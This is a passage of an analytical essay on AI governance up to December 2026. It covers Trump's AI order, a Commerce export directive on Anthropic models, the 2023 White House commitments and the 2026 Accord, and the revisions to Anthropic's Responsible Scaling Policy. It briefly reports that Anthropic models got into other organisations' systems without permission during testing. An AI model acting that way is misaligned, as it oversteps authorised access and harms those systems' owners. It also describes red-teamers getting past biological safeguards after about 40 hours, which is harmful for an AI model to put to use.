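On 2 June Trump did sign an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, officials develop a classified test of how capable a model is at hacking and related tasks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory preclearance, permits or licensing, the last of which was Altman's central request in 2023.

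*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) stressed how far the administration had moved with the order. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" (King & Spalding, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Skadden, 2026) suggested that it could become a foundation for stronger oversight. Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step, but he also wanted mandatory outside testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for automated AI research, and a government power to block models that fail, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's.

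On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a binding power to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, Fortune (2026) reported, and the company switched the models off for everyone to comply. Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had worried that users could get past the models' safeguards, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

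Anthropic objected to the US directive limiting foreign access to its models, saying that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers" (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government didn't publish the directive. The directive ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). In a letter that day, the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. DW reports that during the same episode the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

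For eighteen days, then, the United States had something like the revocable licence Altman proposed in his testimony, but without the specialist agency, published tests that companies could prepare for, or independent auditors he had also proposed.

On 4 August White House staff showed companies the voluntary testing framework that the June order had called for. It applies only to closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private, and it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Various officials, rather than a single office, would conduct the review. During the 30 days a developer would also have to restrict its employees' access to the model and log who used it. Amodei warned in 2023 that bad actors could repurpose powerful open-source models, which the framework doesn't cover.

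The White House also had no plans to publish the framework, Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies at the August meeting couldn't photograph the document and were working largely from memory. It also reported that the document contained no process for telling the public about incidents. Altman's written testimony had asked for developers to publish their test results.

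According to Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an alternative in July, a standards body that would test frontier models across the whole industry, and other AI leaders endorsed it. A shared body could give companies the common, known tests that the August framework lacks. But a failed test could stop a release only if a law required it or companies kept a promise to hold the model back.

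In October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early December, its most visible act had been to set deadlines for voluntary promises that companies had made in a September accord. When the White House unveiled that accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

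| Federal measure or proposal | What it involves for labs | Binding on labs? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Reporting safety tests of the largest models | Yes, until January 2025 |
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Early government access to models | No |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Up to 30 days' access before release | No |
| Export directive, June 2026 | No foreign access to two Anthropic models | Yes, for 18 days |
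| Hassabis's standards body, July 2026 | Common tests across the industry | No, a proposal |
| White House framework, August 2026 | Review of closed models before release | No |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Deadlines for voluntary promises | No |

### Wrong or early?

Government testing before release, one part of the 2023 proposals, took about three years to become federal policy, and it did so in a voluntary form confined largely to cyber risk. In May 2025 all of the proposals would probably have been judged failures, but nineteen months later that judgment looks too harsh for testing. The delay also fits what Altman and Amodei had said about danger. Altman tied licences to systems that didn't exist yet, and Amodei asked senators to legislate for a risk two or three years off. The federal government waited until models could visibly do harm and then moved within months. To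 the extent that Altman and Amodei made a mistake, it was to think that a warning would be enough to make the government act before the danger had been demonstrated.

Neither Altman nor Amodei gave a deadline for the licensing agency, so the question is strictly still open, but there is little reason to think the agency is merely late. The administration has ruled out compulsory licensing in writing, and opponents object to the agency itself. Sacks calls it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, and predicts that models would queue for approval while China faced no such delay. Amodei replies that the rules he supports exempt smaller companies. Neither he nor Altman foresaw in 2023 that the government might block a model without any licensing law, by using export controls and without disclosing its reasons. A lab that had planned only for "regulation" or "no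 regulation" would have been unprepared when this happened that June.

The proposals for an international inspector and a yearly limit on capability growth have fared worst. By December 2026, no authority could inspect an AI project in another country, and no government had endorsed a numerical limit on growth. OpenAI's ten-year horizon runs to 2033, so there is still time to adopt them, but the summits moved away from them as AI improved.

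The labs' later recollections are a poor guide to what they proposed in 2023. In July of that year, Amodei asked the Senate to require models to pass tests before release. In his 2026 essay, however, he writes that Anthropic concluded transparency was the right approach for 2023 and 2024, because detailed rules written too soon might miss the real risks. That view is reasonable and may describe what the company decided later, but a reader who relied on the essay would think Anthropic had asked for less than it did, and would give its expectations too much credit.

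OpenAI's post also proposed two steps that could be taken before an international agency existed. Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the agency's likely rules, and national governments would then put those rules into effect. The post didn't predict that either step would happen, so this proposal can't be scored as a forecast. By December 2026, the United States was still on the first step at the federal level.

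## Voluntary commitments meant to last until laws replaced them

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test their models voluntarily. Four days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked senators to make safety tests compulsory. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. As written, the promises were to last only until regulation replaced them. By December 2026 no federal law had replaced them, and six companies had made new promises to a different president.

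### Eight promises to the Biden White House

The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders look for dangers in their models before release. In this practice, called red-teaming, testers attack a model as a malicious user would, for example by asking it for help with a biological weapon. The companies also promised to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments, to protect model weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model), and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four promises, which were about public trust, were to label AI-made sound and images, publish each model's abilities and limits, research harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI for problems such as climate change and cancer.

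*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a change in which models the commitments covered. In July 2023, they covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then released. A company some way behind the leaders could therefore have kept releasing new models without the commitments ever applying. When a second group of companies signed, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

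Some of the promises called for outside oversight, but PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) reports that neither the companies nor the White House said who would audit the technology or hold anyone to account.

### A stopgap with no end date

According to the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, the companies intended their promises to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", which implies that they expected such regulations. In the same document, the White House wrote that managing AI "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement", and that it would pursue bipartisan legislation. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst quoted in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the promises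 a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules.

The clause has no date or probability, and it is vague about what would fulfil it. Several states and the European Union have since passed AI laws that overlap with some of the promises. A company could argue that one of these laws has released it from part of what it signed, and a critic could reply that only a federal law counts, because the wording supports either reading.

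The companies and the White House also didn't plan for the possibility that regulation would never arrive. They set no date for reviewing the promises and named no one to check on them if Congress failed to act or a later president opposed the idea. The lack of an expiry date helped in one respect, because the promises couldn't lapse just because Congress was slow. But the companies had only said they intended to keep the promises. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) said the commitments "will remain in effect", which is firmer than anything the companies had signed.

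### After the change of president

At first, regulation seemed to be on its way. President Biden's executive order on AI came 101 days after the first companies made their promises, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) describes the order as having "built on" those promises. The order's reporting rule made part of what the companies had promised compulsory, but President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after it was signed.

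Wang and colleagues point out that nobody revoked the promises, so the voluntary measure outlived the binding one. But the Biden administration, which had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, had left office, and its successor had other priorities. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes the Trump administration's July 2025 plan as a roadmap for keeping America's lead in AI. The three orders issued with it, none of which was a substitute for the 2023 promises, covered ideological neutrality in the models that federal agencies buy, faster construction of data centres, and AI exports.

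### How well the companies kept their promises

To check whether companies had kept their promises, Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. The promise about societal risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. Two researchers scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises.

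On average, companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The sixteen companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but 17% matches the individual company scores.) They did best on labelling AI-made sound and images, averaging 92%, partly because companies that make neither automatically got full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. All sixteen reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

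A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Companies had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some of the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

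It is also hard to tell whether the promises changed what companies did. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the promises better. The evidence stops three weeks before Trump took office, so the scores cover only how companies behaved under the government that had asked for the promises.

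These results show that a company could leave about half of the indicators without public evidence and without penalty, so the commitments were a light burden. That gives companies less reason to worry about being stuck with a temporary burden when no law arrives. The lack of a law probably mattered more to people who were relying on the promises in the meantime.

### The Accord of September 2026

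On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, alongside the chief executives of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects part of the accord's wording to incidents at three of the companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

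Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, during both training and use. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

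The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies and the White House published a schedule. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitment on board oversight is softer. Each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

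Stan notes that audits have no deadline for completion, and auditors may start work before any minimum standards exist. They judge whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A lab with modest controls that work could therefore pass, while a lab with more ambitious controls could fail if they fall short of its aims.

The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that no public authority will receive the auditors' reports or be able to impose sanctions. The government can pressure labs in other ways. In June, for example, an export directive made Anthropic switch off two models. But the Accord doesn't tie any of these measures to its deadlines.

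### The two sets of promises compared

| | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| Testing | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders | Monitoring during training and use |
| Outside scrutiny | Rewards for reporting flaws; no named auditor | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Theft of model weights | Cybersecurity, insider-threat checks, limited access | No specific promise |
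| Sharing information | With other companies and governments | Regular meetings between the companies |
| Public reporting | Abilities, limits and safety tests | No promise |
| AI-made sound and images | Labels or watermarks | No promise |
| Bias and privacy | Research | No promise |
| Board oversight | No promise | An independent committee |
| Deadlines | None | Set in December 2026 |
| If a law arrives | The promises end | The companies keep the controls anyway |
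| Penalties | None | None |

The Accord covers fewer subjects than the 2023 commitments, but it is more specific about who inside a company must check its work. The biggest loss is public reporting. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 commitments only because companies had published so much, and they recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each kind of company and open to public verification. The Accord is more precise and better suited to its signatories, helped by the December deadlines and a shorter list of companies, but it is no more open to public verification. Outsiders will be able to confirm that a company has hired an auditor, but may never learn what the auditor found.

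The companies' assumptions about the law also differ between the two texts. In 2023 they promised to act until regulation arrived. In the Accord they wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they were committed to the steps regardless. No outcome could prove this wrong, so it is nearly useless as a forecast. But it is a more durable promise than the 2023 one because it doesn't depend on Congress.

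### Did law replace the promises?

In the three years and four months after the first companies signed, no federal regulation covering "substantially the same issues" was in force for long. Biden's order covered part of the same ground for a while, and the state and European laws cover some of it now. The 2023 clause has no deadline, so the forecast could still come true. So far, regulation has been late, partial and weaker than the White House led people to expect.

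Instead, labs made more promises, with the Seoul pledges to publish safety frameworks in 2024 and the Accord in September 2026, eight weeks after the White House had shown labs its voluntary testing scheme. The Accord didn't formally replace the 2023 commitments, which were to last until regulation arrived. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed both, so on paper their promises to the public in the middle column of the table all still apply.

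### Templates for law or substitutes for it

Defenders of voluntary promises see them as drafts of later laws. Companies can try different ways of meeting a goal before a legislature requires one of them, and Biden's order is the best evidence that governments build on the results. The Seoul promises also led companies to publish the safety frameworks that METR compares, and some state laws now require similar disclosures.

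The order is weaker evidence than it looks, though. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* records that the White House was already drafting the order when the first companies signed. The commitments may have influenced its contents, but the White House would probably have issued it without them.

Critics believe that voluntary promises remove the pressure to pass laws. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Görgen argues that the Accord turned self-regulation from a bet by companies into state policy. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) similarly says the Accord made self-regulation Washington's formal response to the year's safety failures, and reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, treated it as mission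 accomplished.

The critics' argument fits 2026 better than 2023. The Biden administration accepted the companies' promises but still imposed a binding order, so the promises evidently didn't satisfy it. Congress then passed no AI law, but it had also failed to pass a data privacy law that industry wanted, so its inaction hardly needs a special explanation. In 2026 President Trump openly used self-policing as an alternative to new rules. But he had resisted such rules before anyone signed the Accord, so the Accord may have given him a better argument for a decision he had already made.

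In both years the president's view of regulation seems to have mattered more than the promises. A company that promises to do something "until regulation arrives" is therefore counting on election results as well as on Congress, and the 2023 signatories made their promises sixteen months before a presidential election.

At least one company that signed the Accord is still asking for laws. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, Amodei had published another essay by 3 December, with a five-part plan for what AI legislation should include.

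## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the regulation it was meant to lead to

The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 promised to keep to them until regulation arrived. Two months later, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it hoped would help bring about regulation. In it, the company promised to hold back dangerous models until it had safeguards to match. It expected competitors to copy the policy, and it hoped governments would help with safeguards that no company could manage alone. In February 2026, with little sign of that help, Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold models back even if its competitors did not.

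### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic built the RSP from if-then commitments, under which a model that gained certain dangerous capabilities would require stricter protections against misuse and theft. It grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, which were essentially chat programs. ASL-3 was for models that could help people with modest skills and resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic described both levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it couldn't yet tell what those models would require.

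In May 2025, Anthropic was still promising to wait if its safeguards weren't ready. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The commitment was unilateral, meaning Anthropic would have to wait even if its competitors carried on.

When it announced the rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) described how it had expected the original to reduce risk. Employees would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and so build them faster. Other labs would introduce similar policies, in what Anthropic calls a race to the top, and these might become industry standards or inform laws. At each capability threshold, Anthropic would add its own safeguards and use its test results to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. The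 highest thresholds might require safeguards that no company could provide alone, such as defenses against a foreign state's best hackers. Anthropic hoped that by then "the world would clearly see the dangers" and governments would help.

The pressure on employees did not depend on outsiders, but everything else relied on a forecast of what competitors or governments would do. Anthropic wrote this account in 2026, and such accounts can be unreliable, as Amodei's recollection of what he had asked of the Senate shows. But it fits METR's 2023 description of such policies as a first step towards stricter rules based on testing.

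### The escape clauses

The original RSP had a narrow escape clause. Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in "a situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as it could. Ordinary competition did not justify loosening the restrictions. Anthropic wrote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

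METR proposed a broader clause in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR devise the idea of such policies and has worked full time at Anthropic since January 2025, reprints it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Under the clause, a lab could continue if it believed that other developers posed unacceptably high risks and it had "exhausted other avenues", including campaigning intensively for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. It would also have to say that the risk of catastrophe was immediate, "not future hypothetical".

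In these clauses, Anthropic and METR both assumed that the evidence would be clear when the time came, since a lab can't announce an immediate danger unless its tests have found one. Anthropic also assumed governments would be partners in an emergency that someone else had caused. METR allowed that governments might ignore a lab's warnings, but still expected the lab to work with them on immediate limits for every developer, including the lab itself.

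Anthropic moved closer to METR's position in October 2024. Under the RSP's new wording, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the danger from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. Karnofsky writes that the RSP has always included language about revising key commitments if other developers don't follow similar ones. That description fits the 2024 clause better than the 2023 one, which was about emergencies and rogue states.

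### Which hopes came true

Anthropic concluded in a February 2026 review that the pressure on its own employees had worked. To meet the ASL-3 standard, researchers developed better classifiers, which are separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. Karnofsky believes the company would not have got this far without something like the RSP, because the work needed people in many departments who had other priorities. He is less sure that it was worth all the effort. He also worries that the policy led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights and neglect duller security work.

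Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, questioned this success in a comment on Karnofsky's post. He guessed that anyone could get past the safeguards of almost any model with about ten hours of effort, which would hardly delay someone making a biological weapon. Another commenter pointed out that the example Habryka cited concerned a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 safeguards did not cover at the time. One of the people behind that example added that his team had later got past the biological safeguards too, after about 40 hours of work. The team reported the flaw, which has since been fixed. The safeguards are evidently better than Habryka suggested, but a determined group could still defeat them.

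Competitors did adopt similar policies, as Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so "within a few months", and several governments have since required large developers to publish a safety framework. This success was real but limited, because labs and legislators mostly copied the practice of having a framework. Karnofsky writes that regulation has not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, so they find it much easier to require what companies already do. If he is right, the RSP could never have been much of a template for a compulsory pause, because no company had paused.

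Anthropic acknowledged that its other hopes had failed. It said its thresholds had created little agreement about the risks, and that "government action on AI safety has moved slowly". It blamed a political shift towards competitiveness and economic growth, and said discussion of safety had yet to gain much traction at the federal level. It still thought governments could act, but no longer expected them to act just because AI had become more capable. Within four months, more capable models did prompt the US government to act, though mostly through voluntary measures.

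Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were approaching the higher safety levels. RAND, a research organisation, has described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and expects companies would need national security agencies' help to achieve it. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It chose instead to rewrite the RSP before its models reached those levels.

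### The grey zone

Anthropic had expected its tests to show when a model became dangerous. Instead, it reached a point where the tests can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", and Karnofsky calls it a "grey zone".

Biology is the clearest example. A lab can quickly test whether a model knows the facts that someone making a biological weapon would need. If the model fails, it is unlikely to be much help. Once the model passes most of these tests, the lab can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, because answering questions is very different from guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work.

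In May 2025, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It then tried to find out whether the risk was high, partly by supporting a large randomised laboratory trial. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, the company still had no compelling evidence. Laboratory trials are also slow, so more powerful models are available by the time the results come in.

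The uncertainty matters because a cautious company and a government need different evidence to act. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a lab adds safeguards unless it can show that the yearly risk of a disaster is below 1 in 1,000, while legislators act only when someone shows that it is above 1 in 10. If the tests can't distinguish between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the lab has to add safeguards, but the legislators don't act. Anthropic said that, in its own experience, it could take precautions while in doubt, but its doubt made "a weak external case" for asking others to do the same.

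Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk, but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance. Both the original policy and METR's escape clause relied on such a line. That mistake explains the failure better than politics alone, because Anthropic's biological tests would not have provided clear evidence even to a government willing to act on it.

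The grey zone also gave Anthropic a reason to judge its own models leniently. If it had found that a model crossed one of the highest thresholds, the RSP would have required it to pause or slow down, which Karnofsky thought would badly damage the company with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the thresholds, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. One commenter replied that this cast doubt on the company's ability to govern itself, and that Anthropic had relieved the pressure by removing the consequences. Karnofsky answered that he meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives. That doesn't remove the concern, because employees who worry about damaging their company can be lenient without being told to.

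### Version 3.0 and the end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which came into force on 24 February 2026, lists what Anthropic plans to do at each capability threshold and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two are close for models that can help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, because Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better. They differ more for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such AI make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe, but it says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

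Anthropic now relies on two kinds of document for much of what the promise to pause was meant to achieve. It sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and later grades its progress towards them. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risks. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. In version 3.0 of the policy, a model was highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

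Anthropic may decide that the industry is creating a high level of risk and still go ahead, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. It then has to compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve. These duties resemble those in METR's escape clause, but Anthropic no longer has to exhaust the alternatives first.

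The policy still requires Anthropic to delay a model in some circumstances. Appendix A contains commitments that bind Anthropic only if its competitors behave in a stated way.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
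| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

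These scenarios leave out a very plausible case in which several labs develop highly capable models at about the same time and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic then has no clear lead and can't say that all its competitors are careful, so Appendix A doesn't require it to delay. Nor does it require a delay when Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors, because both duties to delay depend on clear or strong evidence about other companies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. OpenAI had the same difficulty in 2019, when it couldn't find out how far other groups had got in copying GPT-2.

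Karnofsky describes the appendix as a way to signal intentions, not a solution to the coordination problem, and considers both its benefits and its drawbacks "pretty low". He opposed a stricter rule, such as pausing unless competitors were known to be careful, because it could commit Anthropic to a major sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea. Anthropic has promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do, so one critic exaggerated in complaining that it now promises only to be as safe as the least safe company. The complaint is closer to the truth for the most advanced models.

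### What changed before and after version 3.0

Anthropic (2026) lists most of the RSP's nine versions, and its reasons for them, on a page that it updates with each change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a full changelog.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels and the promise to hold models back |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; an overall case for safety replaces fixed tests |
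| 2.1 | March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes; the AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Company plans separated from industry recommendations; no unilateral promise to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
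| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The AI research threshold revised again; fewer employees guaranteed the full Risk Report |

Anthropic had been loosening particular rules since 2024. Version 2.0 of the policy extended the time between rounds of testing from three months to six, after the company finished one round three days late. Version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before Anthropic's models reached the level below. Both changes had sensible explanations, and neither changed the promise to hold models back, but they show that the company found detailed promises hard to keep well before it gave up the main one.

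In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where Appendix A didn't require a pause. The company called this a clarification because it had always been free to pause. The sentence is useful evidence of Anthropic's intentions, but it creates no new obligation.

Anthropic also revised the threshold for automated AI research twice, in versions 3.1 and 3.4. This threshold determines whether a model is highly capable and therefore whether Appendix A can require a delay. The wording of version 3.0 could mean that AI had doubled either researchers' productivity or the pace of progress. Anthropic chose the pace of progress, which is much harder to double. In its example, developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, for a ninefold combined gain. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years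 into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In version 3.4, Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met if AI is greatly speeding up research but overall progress is steady or slowing. The threshold can also be met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

It was also difficult to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. In February 2026, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached an earlier version of it, but said that it was becoming harder to be confident and that its judgments were more subjective than it would like. In August, Anthropic assessed its newer models in its *Risk Report* (2026), and METR then examined a private version of the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks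 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public can't easily judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

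Five days after METR published its reviews, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it based this on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic said that this model probably hadn't crossed the threshold. The two statements are compatible because version 3.4 allows Anthropic to count expected progress as well as observed progress.

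The filing makes Appendix A more than a hypothetical. Anthropic expects to build highly capable models, so the first half of the appendix's "in the lead" scenario may be satisfied. The second half probably isn't, because OpenAI and Google have models of similar ability, and clear evidence that neither will soon catch up would be hard to find. There is also no strong evidence that every competitor has contained the risk. On the public evidence, Anthropic may have reached the capability that the appendix was written for without triggering either of the appendix's duties to delay.

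### Was a pause ever the point?

Karnofsky argues that critics have misunderstood what RSPs were for. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build a shared understanding of the risks. He lists a substantial voluntary pause as "not a core goal". His earlier 2024 primer on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment supports this account, since it suggests that a company might stop following its commitments if a competitor without them was close to building a more capable model.

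He admits a forecasting error, and thinks METR's 2023 clause was based on overestimates of how much evidence the tests would provide, how much political will there would be, or both. RSPs appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak, a few months after well-known scientists had begun to warn publicly of catastrophe and shortly before the Bletchley summit. He writes that anyone who projected that progress forward would have expected a very different 2026.

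But Karnofsky says the main reason for the rewrite was to fix flaws in the policy's design. He says the lack of regulation did not prompt it, because that was "not a very recent update". He began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened. In the meantime Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2, both of which kept the promise to hold models back. For at least a year, then, the RSP relied on an expectation about governments that one of its main designers no longer held. It would have misled outsiders who read it as a statement of what Anthropic expected, even if nobody intended that.

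Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not a neutral witness. But his critics tend to accept his account of his own views. Habryka says that Karnofsky was clear and consistent in their conversations, unlike other employees. He writes that people at Anthropic told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get this impression and that "Anthropic is responsible for that."

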